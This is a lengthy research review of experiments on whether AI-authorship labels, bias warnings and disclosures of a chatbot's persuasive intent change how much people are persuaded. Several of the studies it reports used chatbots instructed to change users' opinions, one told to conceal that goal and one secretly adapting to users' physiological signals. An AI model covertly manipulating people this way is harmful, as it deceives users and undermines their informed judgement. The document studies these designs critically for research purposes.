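The researchers recruited 1,725 Americans through Prolific and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated one claim from 0 to 100, read a message about it, and rated the claim again. Before reading, participants picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to choose among ten expert AI models, ten human policy experts or ten messages with no stated author. In fact, everyone with the same topic read the same text.

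| Stated author | Average rise in support | Rated accuracy of the message | Willingness to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

Support rose by 9.74 points across the three groups, which saw the message with an AI label, a human label or no label. After adjusting for topic and initial support, Gallegos and colleagues estimated that the message moved readers 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), and 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference is statistically significant, and the labels did not significantly affect accuracy ratings or willingness to share.

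Inattention probably doesn't explain these results. In the AI-label group, 94.6% of participants passed a check on whether they believed the label, and 89.3% did in the human-label group. The check was lenient, since people also passed if they hadn't questioned the authorship until the researchers raised it. Without a label, 39% of participants thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

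### How much influence the label could have removed

The lower end of the interval for the AI label against no label is −1.73 points. The label could therefore have reduced the 9.74-point influence by up to 1.73 points, or about 18%, or increased it by up to about 20%, without the experiment detecting either change.

An equivalence test shows more clearly what the data rule out. The standard error is 0.94, so the 90% interval is 0.11 ± 1.645 × 0.94, or −1.4 to +1.7. The whole interval is within 3 points of zero, and 3 points is the difference that Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to detect. The test would fail with bounds of 1 point. The experiment therefore supports calling the label's effect small, and it makes it very implausible that the label halves a message's influence.

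The 18% figure depends on how much of the 9.74-point rise the messages caused. No group answered the question twice without reading a message, so some of the rise may come from people guessing which way the researchers expected them to move. The second question also showed participants their first answer, which could have discouraged them from changing it. If the messages caused only 7 points of the rise, the label could have removed up to 25% of their influence.

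### Believers, older readers and the right comparison

Gallegos and colleagues also planned an analysis that excluded the 86 people who failed the check on the labels. In this analysis, the AI label reduced persuasion by 1.82 points compared with the human label, just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval −3.74 to 0.10, p = 0.063). This may seem the fairer test, because a label cannot have much effect on readers who don't believe it.

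Excluding people who doubted their label is a problem because belief in a label depends partly on how people respond to the message. The human-label group failed the check about twice as often as the AI-label group. People who doubted that an expert had written the message were probably less impressed by it, so excluding them would raise the average for the human label. The comparison between the AI label and no label supports this reading, because the difference hardly changed (from 0.11 to −0.09) even though the researchers had also excluded people who doubted the AI label. Most of the change in the other comparison must therefore have come from the human-label group.

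The researchers looked for differences by party, education, prior knowledge, experience with AI and age, and found one only for age. Among older participants, the AI label reduced persuasion by 3.13 points compared with the human label (−5.80 to −0.46; p = 0.044 after correcting for the number of tests). That is about a third of the average influence, so it would matter if the effect is real. But the corrected result is only just significant. It also comes from a comparison with a human expert, so older readers may have given the human more credit rather than the AI less.

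Comparing the AI label with no label is more informative for anyone deciding whether to require labels, because most proposals would add a notice to AI-generated text that now has none and leave human-written text unlabeled. The human label on an AI message was deliberately false, so comparing it with the AI label shows roughly what someone would gain by passing off a model's text as a human expert's.

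In a 2023 paper on persuasive content, Zhang and Gosline described people's attitudes as "human favoritism, not AI aversion." The averages in the table fit that description, with the AI label and no label almost level and the human label slightly ahead, but the differences could be due to chance.

Two features of the design limit how far the result generalizes. The label described the model as an expert trained in US policy, which real labels don't do, and this may have restored some of the trust that the word "AI" lost. Participants also read only one short message, on a topic they had thought little about. *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, concludes that labels may improve transparency but are probably not enough by themselves. It suggests considering media literacy education and ways to reduce the reach of AI-generated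 content.

### Labels that make text and images less credible

Other experiments seem to show that labels do work. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported that people found news headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labeled AI-generated. This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and even when humans had written them. Readers apparently took the label to mean that an AI had produced the whole story unsupervised. The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI generated* reports that the researchers recommended marking harmful content as harmful and explaining what an AI label means.

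Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider found that people considered messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced," according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. One of the milder labels would usually be accurate for a post that someone wrote with AI suggestions, so an honest label may lower the post's credibility very little.

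In a 2026 meta-analysis of 41 effects from 31 studies of news, Kim, Lee and Park found that readers rated both the source and the message slightly lower when the label named an AI instead of a human. The drop was larger when a human had actually written the article. Wang and Huang had earlier reviewed 30 experiments in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* and also found a small loss of credibility. They found no overall effect on how readers evaluated the news, but a negative effect for social and political topics.

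An AI label can also make readers worse at telling accurate information from false. Lin and Zhang showed 433 people accurate and false posts about science, with and without an AI label. According to The Debrief, each participant rated eight posts on subjects such as food safety and heart health, and the labeled posts carried a notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI." The label made accurate posts seem less credible and false ones more credible.

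Lin told ScienceBlog (*AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*) that one option is to add a disclaimer to the label, though nobody has validated this. He also cautioned that the posts had no likes or shares, and that attitudes to AI in China, where the team set the experiment, may differ from those in Western countries.

### Lower accuracy ratings, unchanged support

The results on credibility contradict those of Gallegos and colleagues only if lower credibility makes a text less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, measured credibility and persuasion in the same people. They recruited 3,861 British adults from a panel drawn at random from postal addresses, which avoids the reliance on volunteers that is a common weakness of online experiments.

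All participants read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a page of BBC News. Some read a one-sided version with the promise of "a brighter future for all," and others read a version that also covered the drawbacks. For half of the participants, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." Unlike the label in the American experiment, this label did not present the AI as an expert.

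The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (4.1% of the scale's range) and interest in learning more about the policy by 3.2% of the range. Support for basic income fell by 0.022 points on a five-point scale, which is not significant (p = 0.616). The label affected accuracy ratings about equally for the one-sided and the balanced article, so it did not make readers particularly suspicious of advocacy.

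Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy reflects stable political views, while interest is an immediate reaction to the text. This may be true of basic income, but it cannot explain the American results. Gallegos and colleagues chose topics on which people had no settled views, and readers' views shifted by almost 10 points.

The experiment also does not show how far reading an article moved the British participants, because all of them read one and the researchers asked about support only afterwards. If the article moved them very little, a label had little influence to remove. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.7% to +1.6% of the scale's range for the label's effect on support, so the label could have removed a substantial part of a small influence.

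*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found the same split among 2,610 people who interacted with a flattering chatbot. Explicit warnings about flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot (d = −0.11 to −0.18) but did not reduce its influence, while a plain notice that it was an AI changed neither.

### The author's standing and the strength of the argument

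A label might lower readers' opinion of the author without making the argument less persuasive. If so, it should lower ratings of the author more reliably than ratings of the text, and it should hardly affect readers' opinions on the subject.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Irene Rae in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whatever its label, but judged creators who had used AI to be less qualified and to have made less effort. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments by Schilke and Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants. Disclosing AI use made participants trust the discloser less, even if they had already suspected it, because the work seemed less legitimate.

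The prose itself does not seem to cause the loss of trust. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no general penalty for AI-altered posts when readers saw no label.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, measured how individual readers' views of an author changed after disclosure. They gave 261 people in Japan texts such as a political speech, a thank-you letter, a diary entry and an encyclopedia article, and asked them to rate the imaginary author. They then told participants that AI had written some percentage of the text, from 0 to 100, highlighted the supposed AI sentences, and asked for a second rating. GPT-4o had in fact written every text, and the researchers chose the highlighted sentences at random.

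After the disclosure, participants generally found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, where participants complained that the text lacked sincerity and effort. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

Participants answered the same questions before and after being told about the AI, which made it fairly obvious what the researchers were interested in, so some may have lowered their ratings because they thought they should. More importantly for the question of influence, Nakano and colleagues asked about the author, not the topic. A reader of the political speech could have decided that the speaker was lazy and still agreed with him.

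This explanation is incomplete, because labels also lower ratings of the text itself. British readers found the article on basic income less accurate when it was labeled, and the meta-analysis by Kim and colleagues found lower credibility for messages as well as sources. Readers must therefore be rating the text slightly lower without reconsidering the policy.

Readers in the American experiment may have had good reason not to reconsider it. The message on drug imports, for instance, cites the Food and Drug Administration and quotes one of its senior officials, so its credibility depends more on those sources than on whoever assembled them. Gallegos and colleagues note that this evidence-based style may make AI text unusually resistant to labels, and they expect a larger penalty for messages that sound more personal. They also cite political scientist Alexander Coppock, who found that people's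 ratings of political messages do not necessarily match how much the messages persuade them.

The penalty may also be too small to produce a detectable change in readers' opinions. On the 0-to-100 scale that Gallegos and colleagues used, the British label would lower perceived accuracy by about 4.1 points, or 6.4% of their unlabelled average of 63.9. If influence fell by the same proportion, the label would take 0.6 points off the 9.35-point rise among readers who saw no label. The experiment would have needed about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, but it had a little over 500.

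Influence may not fall in proportion to perceived accuracy, but the calculation shows that the two kinds of result are compatible. A label can make a text measurably less credible and slightly less persuasive, and an experiment of ordinary size would detect only the first effect. The loss of persuasiveness would still be real, though negligible in practice for a single reader.

Existing meta-analyses cannot show which of the two possibilities is correct. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants and found AI communicators as persuasive as human ones overall. But its measure of persuasion included perceptions as well as attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and the AI systems ranged from virtual assistants to robot journalists.

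A better test would vary the kind of evidence in the argument. Some readers would see an argument for safer hospital staffing that cites published figures, and others would see one that draws on the writer's own experience as a nurse. Half of each group would see an AI label. Researchers would measure readers' opinions of the author, the text and the policy. If labels mainly affect how readers see the author, the label should have little effect on the argument from figures and a much larger effect on the argument from experience, because a language model has never worked as a nurse. The result would matter for co-written posts, which often combine a model's general claims with a writer's own anecdotes.

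### Where a label did reduce belief

Photographs are an extreme case of evidence that depends on its origin, because a realistic picture of an event loses most of its value as evidence if software made it. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online. Some participants saw no label, and others saw one of several labels beneath the post. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

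In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label (95% confidence interval −0.24 to −0.03). Labels that called the content manipulated or false lowered it by 0.27 and 0.23, respectively. In the second experiment, telling people that AI had generated the image lowered belief by 0.18 standard deviations on average, and a label that also warned that the image could mislead people lowered it by 0.34.

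These reductions in belief are small, but they are measured against the right baseline, so authorship labels can have some effect. Participants said that the labels helped them tell whether the content was true, even when the wording described only how it was made. Taking a label as a sign of falsehood was correct for these images because the researchers had picked only misleading ones, but it would be wrong for an accurate AI-written argument.

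The plain AI label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post. In the first experiment, it changed willingness to share by −0.04 standard deviations (−0.15 to 0.08). People share things for reasons other than believing them, such as amusement, so this label would do little to help a platform slow the spread of misleading images.

In advertising, an AI label changed how people responded to content that was not misleading. MediaCat UK's *AI disclosure* reports research in which telling people that AI had made an advertisement cut click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. People thought the advertisement had taken little effort and assumed the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement stressed the efficiency of machines. The label seems to have worked by changing what people believed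 about the seller, which fits the account of the author's standing. But the drop in clicks could reflect less interest, as with the British article, and does not show that people who read the advertisement found it less convincing.

All these results may soon be out of date. Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. From the reported averages, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among those who had not read the explanation and by about 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues think the explanation made AI seem more normal. They ran the experiment in mid-2024, when 53% of the people they asked said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, a meta-analysis of 440 effects, describe consumers' resistance to AI as rapidly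 evolving and often a product of how researchers study it. If familiarity reduces the penalty, labels will probably protect readers less than these experiments suggest.

### Text without a label

Labeling some posts can change how people read the others. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research that found an implied truth effect, in which items without a credibility warning gained credibility when other items had one. The effect persisted even when researchers explained to participants how they had decided what to label.

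When a platform labels some posts as AI-generated, readers may infer that a person wrote the unlabelled ones. Suppose a feed contains 100 posts, 50 of them AI-generated, and the platform labels 30 of those 50. Of the 70 unlabelled posts, 20 are AI-generated, or 29%, compared with 50% of the whole feed. Readers are therefore right, on average, to be more confident that an unlabelled post is human work, but they are wrong about the 20 AI-generated posts that the platform missed. Anyone who wants to spread AI text covertly has an incentive to avoid the label.

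The American experiment gives a rough idea of how much influence such posts could gain. The human label increased persuasion by 1.16 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −0.69 to 3.00), while the AI label had almost no effect. If readers came to treat every unlabelled post as the work of a human expert, the 20 missed posts would each gain about a point of influence and the 30 labelled ones would lose almost nothing, so partial labelling would slightly increase the influence of AI text. The estimates are too imprecise to establish this, and most readers would not assume that an unlabelled post came from an expert. But the results show that comparing an AI label with no label could miss what happens once readers are used to labels, even though it is the right way to measure a law's immediate effect.

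It is uncertain whether AI labels have this side effect. Wittenberg and colleagues consider it a risk, but they cite Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments as evidence against it. Warnings that a claim is false also differ from notices about who wrote it, since people can know that a human wrote something and still doubt it. In the British experiment, the label did not increase people's general concern about online misinformation, but measuring that concern would not have revealed greater trust in unlabelled articles.

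Labels might instead spread distrust. In an earlier experiment, Jakesch and four colleagues showed people human-written profiles of Airbnb hosts. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. A feed in which some posts carry AI labels is such a mixture, so its readers may react more strongly than people who see a single labelled message, as in the experiments on policy. Mistaken labels would add to the harm. Kim and colleagues found a larger penalty for human-written articles, which suggests that honest human writers could lose the most.

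Posts written with an opinionated assistant will probably go unlabelled, because the writer has typed part of the text and edited the rest. Wittenberg and colleagues expect much AI-generated content to escape detection even when it isn't mixed with human writing. To find out how labels affect readers' responses to these unlabelled posts, researchers would have to show people whole feeds, vary the share of AI-assisted posts that carry a label, and measure opinions on the topics of the unlabelled ones. A comparison group would see the same feed without labels.

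## Experiments that tell chatbot users what they face

Chatbot users usually know that a model is writing the replies, so they learn less from an AI label than readers of a post do. But chatbot users may not know that someone has instructed the chatbot to change their minds. Researchers have tested notices about a chatbot's identity, its possible bias and its purpose. Some notices made no measurable difference, and others cut the chatbot's influence by about half.

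### What people do when they recognise persuasion

In Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them. Someone who receives a message draws on what she knows about the topic, the person behind the message and the tactics persuaders use. When she recognises a tactic, she interprets the message differently. A chatbot's statistic about rent control looks like plain information to a user who thinks the chatbot is answering her question. Once she learns that it has instructions to persuade her, she has a reason to wonder which statistics it left out. She may still find the argument good and accept it.

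### One chatbot and three conditions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with an intent disclosure among 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's rule on identity disclosure took effect. Each participant rated one of 60 policy proposals, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers chose proposals on which chatbots had been persuasive in an earlier British experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues.

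The researchers ran the chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and instructed it to argue for the proposal with facts and evidence. They presented the conversation to every participant as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy."

Participants in the control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group saw the AI label, first on a card that stayed up for at least ten seconds and then on a banner throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with the intent disclosure added, which described the chatbot's method and its instruction to conceal its goal. Their banner stated that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion." The chatbot's server had no record of which notice a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adjust its arguments to the notice.

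| Measure | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in support (0 to 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Recognised an attempt to persuade (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Argued back while reading (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Felt that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The last three rows are estimates from the researchers' statistical models for someone who was initially neutral on the proposal.

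### The AI label

After adjustment for where participants started, the average rise differed by 0.06 points between those who saw the AI label and the control group. Before adjustment, the rise was half a point larger with the label, because the participants who saw it had started 1.74 points lower. In the researchers' model, each point lower at the start goes with a rise about 0.3 points larger, which accounts for 1.74 × 0.3 = 0.5 points.

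The equivalence test, which used bounds of ±3.7 points, supports calling the label's effect negligible. The estimated difference was 0.06 points with a standard error of 1.23, so the nearer bound is 3.0 standard errors from the estimate (p = .002). The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, falls within the bounds.

The test would have succeeded with bounds as narrow as 2.1 points, so the label could have removed about 2 of the 12.6 points, or a sixth of the chatbot's influence, but probably not much more.

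Participants noticed the label, and 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. It probably failed because they already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. After the conversation, 98% to 99% of people in every group said so, including those who had seen no label. Almost 30% of the control group said they remembered a label, though they had not been shown one.

### The intent disclosure

Adding the chatbot's intent and instructions to the notice reduced the rise in support by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2), or 54% of the 12.6-point shift in the control group. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that this disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 proposals, but only about eight people per proposal saw it, and their method pulls each estimate toward the overall average. The similar reductions in the more persuadable half of the proposals (7.6 points) and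 the less persuadable half (6.2 points) are more informative.

The other measures fit the persuasion knowledge model. People who saw the disclosure were more aware of an attempt to persuade them and reported looking for flaws in the chatbot's arguments more often. In their messages, 15.5% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced," compared with 7.1% of the control group. They also felt less warmly toward the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier.

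These measures can't establish that recognition caused the resistance, because participants answered them after giving their final opinion. A participant who had rejected the proposal might have inferred afterwards that she had argued against it. The question about persuasion also resembles the wording of the disclosure, so a higher score may show only that participants had read the disclosure.

The control group's answers show that many people had noticed the persuasion without being told about it. Their average of 4.6 is above the middle of the scale, as one would expect when a campaign's chatbot argues for the campaign's policy. The disclosure therefore confirmed what many participants already suspected and gave them the details. Even after seeing the chatbot's instructions to conceal its goal, participants on average leaned toward denying that it had tried to manipulate them.

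Some of the reduction may reflect what people reported, not what they believed. A person who has just read that a chatbot has instructions to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. Asking again weeks later, in an apparently unrelated survey, would make that reluctance less likely to affect the answers.

About a fifth of the people who saw the intent disclosure didn't remember it correctly afterwards. If it affected only those who remembered it, its effect on them was larger than the group average. Dividing the average reduction of 6.66 points by 0.777, the share of people whose recall the disclosure changed, gives 8.6 points. But this figure is too high if the disclosure made some people cautious before they forgot it, which may have happened.

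Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't tell whether people reacted to the intent, the method or the attempt at concealment, because the disclosure revealed all three together. They also note that it may lose its effect as users get used to such notices, and that it depended on honest reporting by whoever ran the chatbot. The researchers quoted the real instructions, but a campaign could publish milder ones, so they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. The chatbot still raised support by 6.3 points among people who had read exactly what it would try to do.

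### A warning about what models can do

Quoting a chatbot's instructions requires its operator's cooperation, but anyone can warn users that models can be prompted to persuade. Orchinik and Rand tested whether this general warning would be enough. In their first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some participants in each experiment read the warning first.

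The researchers' main estimate is that the warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). This figure is an average of the percentage reductions across topics and conditions, which can differ considerably from the percentage reduction in the average change. For example, if a chatbot moves people 4 points on one topic and 12 on another, and a warning removes 3 points from each, the reductions are 75% and 25%, which average 50%. But the average change falls from 8 points to 5, a reduction of only 38%.

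Measured in points, the warnings reduced the change by 2.06 on average (0.73 to 3.40). Participants without a warning moved by 8.42 points, so the reduction was only 24%. The warnings helped by either calculation, but "about half" is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. The paper has also not been peer reviewed.

In the second experiment, the general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, and the specific one, which also named the chatbot's position, reduced it by 3.5. The difference was not significant (p = 0.86), but this does not show that naming the position adds nothing. The standard error of the difference, calculated from the reported test, is about 1.6 points, so the specific warning could have been anywhere from 3 points less effective than the general one to 3 points more effective. The experiment could easily have missed an additional benefit as large as that of the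 general warning.

The addition might matter less in a chat than in a text editor. The chatbot argued against most participants' existing views, so they could see which side it was on from its first message. A writer who receives one suggestion at a time cannot work this out as quickly.

### A warning about political bias

In both of these experiments, participants learned that somebody might have set the chatbot to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison instead tested warnings that attributed the bias to training data. They ran their experiment, published as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026.

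Each participant held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1 over three rounds of messages, and the model had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

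The directed warning came in two versions. In the light one, Republicans read that the training data included progressive websites and academic sources, and Democrats read that it included cable news and X. It reduced the chatbot's influence by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%). The heavy version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, and information about his donations to the opposing side. It reduced the chatbot's influence by 28% (16% to 40%). Among people who had strongly held the misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy version.

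The undirected warning had almost no effect. People who read it ended up 0.026 points closer to the misconception than the control group, with a standard error of 0.089. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 points further from the misconception to 0.20 points closer, so the warning could have increased the influence by up to 12% or removed up to 17% of it. Both directed warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the undirected one.

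Orchinik and Rand's general warning helped without naming a direction. Whether a warning gives people something to fear may matter more. Most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected warning was reassuring. It described diverse training data, a design intended to give balanced answers and companies' efforts to reduce bias, and only then advised readers to treat the answers as "helpful tools," so someone could finish it trusting the chatbot more than before.

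The directed warnings did not mention a motive either, but they gave people a political opponent to resist. Participants who saw the heavy version wrote and argued more, according to a language model that compared pairs of transcripts. They did not become detectably more dismissive. As in the British experiment, people resisted by engaging with the chatbot.

The warned participants seem to have distrusted the chatbot in general rather than corrected for the bias they had read about. A Republican who supports rent control and learns that ChatGPT leans left should find its case against rent control more persuasive, because it is arguing against its supposed bias. Yet the warnings also reduced persuasion among people like this, whose misconception went against their own party's position. This evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison divides the sample into smaller groups.

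The warnings also worked whether or not they described the model fairly. Republicans and Democrats read opposite accounts of the same chatbot, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. The researchers told participants in the debriefing that research on the direction of these biases was still inconclusive. A politician could presumably get the same result by calling a balanced chatbot biased.

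### When people think they are talking to a human

The AI label in the British experiment had little chance to work because nearly everyone recognised that they were talking to a chatbot. A label could matter more to people who would otherwise have taken the chatbot for a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. They asked 955 Americans and others from an online panel to explain a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief for two rounds, using facts and evidence. The researchers told participants that they were talking to either an AI or an "expert."

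Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Instructing the model to sound more human made no significant difference either. The researchers conclude that the chatbot persuaded people through the evidence it gave, not because it was an AI.

The word "expert" only implied a human. In comments at the end, 45% of the expert group clearly described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. This group was also more likely to drop out (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

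Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. It favoured a model without the descriptions and speaking styles by about 518,000 to 1. The model that included them also contained many combinations of these features with the type of belief, and the calculation penalises such additions. The result is therefore strong evidence against the whole set of effects, but it is a poor estimate of how small the effect of the word "AI" might be.

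A newer experiment did find that a chatbot changed people's minds less when they knew it was an AI. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in Britain and the United States with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Participants who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with Claude Sonnet 4. Their confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by 12.9 points when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they expected people to feel less threatened by a machine, but participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

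Part of the gap may arise because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, leaving roughly 180 in that group. Including them would reduce the difference from 5.9 points to about 4 if they had changed their views as much as the AI group did, and to 1.7 if they had not changed their views at all. The researchers found no differences in age, education or initial belief between the excluded and remaining participants, but these checks don't show how much the conversation changed the views of those who had seen through the deception.

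Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of chatbots and care more about the source when a question concerns their own health. Their experiment does not rule out that disclosing a bot's identity would make it less persuasive if it otherwise passed for human, even though the same disclosure is useless in a window marked "chatbot."

### A notice that people saw but did not act on

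Advertising labels in a chat should work well if telling people a persuader's purpose were always enough. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. They randomly designated one book in five as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them.

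Another group used the same kind of chatbot after reading that it would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" on each of those products. In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the notice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 12.5 points to an increase of 1.1. Without the notice, the chatbot had raised the share about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, so the notice could have removed up to 30% of the chatbot's influence. The notice is very unlikely to have had as large an effect as the British intent disclosure.

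These readers had less reason to resist than someone discussing politics. The sponsored books were no worse on average, because the researchers had picked them at random, and most participants had no earlier choice to defend. A person can believe a notice and reasonably decide that it doesn't matter. Many readers also failed to connect the labels with the chatbot's behaviour. When asked afterwards whether the system had favoured any products, and which ones, people who had seen the labels averaged only 35% for accuracy.

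A notice can also lower people's opinion of a chatbot more clearly than it changes their views. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a chatbot that secretly adapted to its users' physiological signals. When the researchers revealed this, ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness dropped sharply, but the direction of attitude change did not shift in the same way. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity could also explain the lower ratings.

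### What participants learned from each notice

The table compares the notices by what they added to what participants already knew. The sizes of the reductions can't be compared directly because the topics, chatbots and measures differed.

| Experiment and notice | What was probably new to participants | Reduction in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: AI label | Almost nothing | None detected; at most about a sixth |
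| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr: label with intent and instructions | The exact goal, the method and the concealment | 54% |
| Orchinik and Rand: warnings about persuasion | That someone can instruct a model to persuade | 48%, or 24% when calculated from average points |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison: undirected warning | That models may have some remaining bias | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison: directed warnings | That the model leaned toward the opposing party | 23% and 28% |
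| Boissin and colleagues: "AI" instead of "expert" | That the partner was not a human expert | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues: "AI" instead of a named human role | That the partner was not human | 45%, possibly less |
| Salvi and colleagues: warning and "Sponsored" labels | Which products the chatbot would promote | 14%, not significant |

Notices without new information did not work, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. But new information was not enough. Participants in the experiment by Boissin and colleagues could learn something new from the word "AI," and the book buyers learned which products the chatbot was promoting, yet neither notice had a clear effect. The notices that worked best in political conversations gave people a reason to suspect that the chatbot was selecting arguments to use against them, because of either an instruction or a partisan lean.

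This may also help explain why warnings failed in co-writing. Writers were told that their assistant was biased, but they probably got no hint that anyone had instructed it to take a side, and knowing of a motive might have made them more careful. Alternatively, warnings may work better in conversations because a user can answer the chatbot's arguments one by one, while a writer is busy with her own. Giving Orchinik and Rand's general warning to people who write with a slanted assistant would help decide between these explanations, because it would keep the wording but change the task.

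### The cost to truthful persuasion

The political chatbots in these experiments mostly made accurate claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used language models to extract 12,681 factual claims from their chatbot's messages and check them against the web, and the models rated 95.7% as accurate. Accurate claims can still give a one-sided picture, so people had good reason to be careful. But the intent disclosure halved the effect of a largely truthful case without participants needing to find an error in it.

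The drawback of warnings is clearer in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, because the chatbot was arguing for the consensus of academic economists. The warnings left people closer to their misconceptions than they would have been without them. Economists can be wrong, and the belief that governments should budget like households is partly a judgement about policy. Still, a warning that helps people resist a misleading chatbot would also have made these participants resist a correction. Ballot and colleagues found that people who knew they were talking to an AI gave up less of their belief in a conspiracy theory. If that result holds up, even a plain identity disclosure can have this drawback.

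Whether a notice that weakens persuasion does more good than harm depends on what chatbots are used for. Suppose 80 of every 100 persuasive conversations move people 10 points toward an accurate view and 20 move them 10 points away from one. The net gain is 800 − 200 = 600 points. A notice that halves the effect of every conversation reduces the gain to 300, so people end up less accurate on average than they would without it. If the proportions are reversed, the same notice halves a net loss of 600 points. This count ignores a person's interest in knowing that someone is trying to influence her, which is a reason for disclosure even when the influence would do her good.

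Warnings can do damage beyond a single conversation. After the heavy warning, people trusted AI chatbots slightly less (d = −0.10) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their own opinions (d = −0.20). In the British experiment, participants who saw the intent disclosure judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured harsher penalties for it. An honest public health campaign that disclosed its purpose might draw the same reaction. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI after their warnings, and their confidence interval excludes a drop of more than about 2.4 points out of 100. A warning that describes what people can do with any model may therefore do less damage than one that portrays a particular model as a political opponent.

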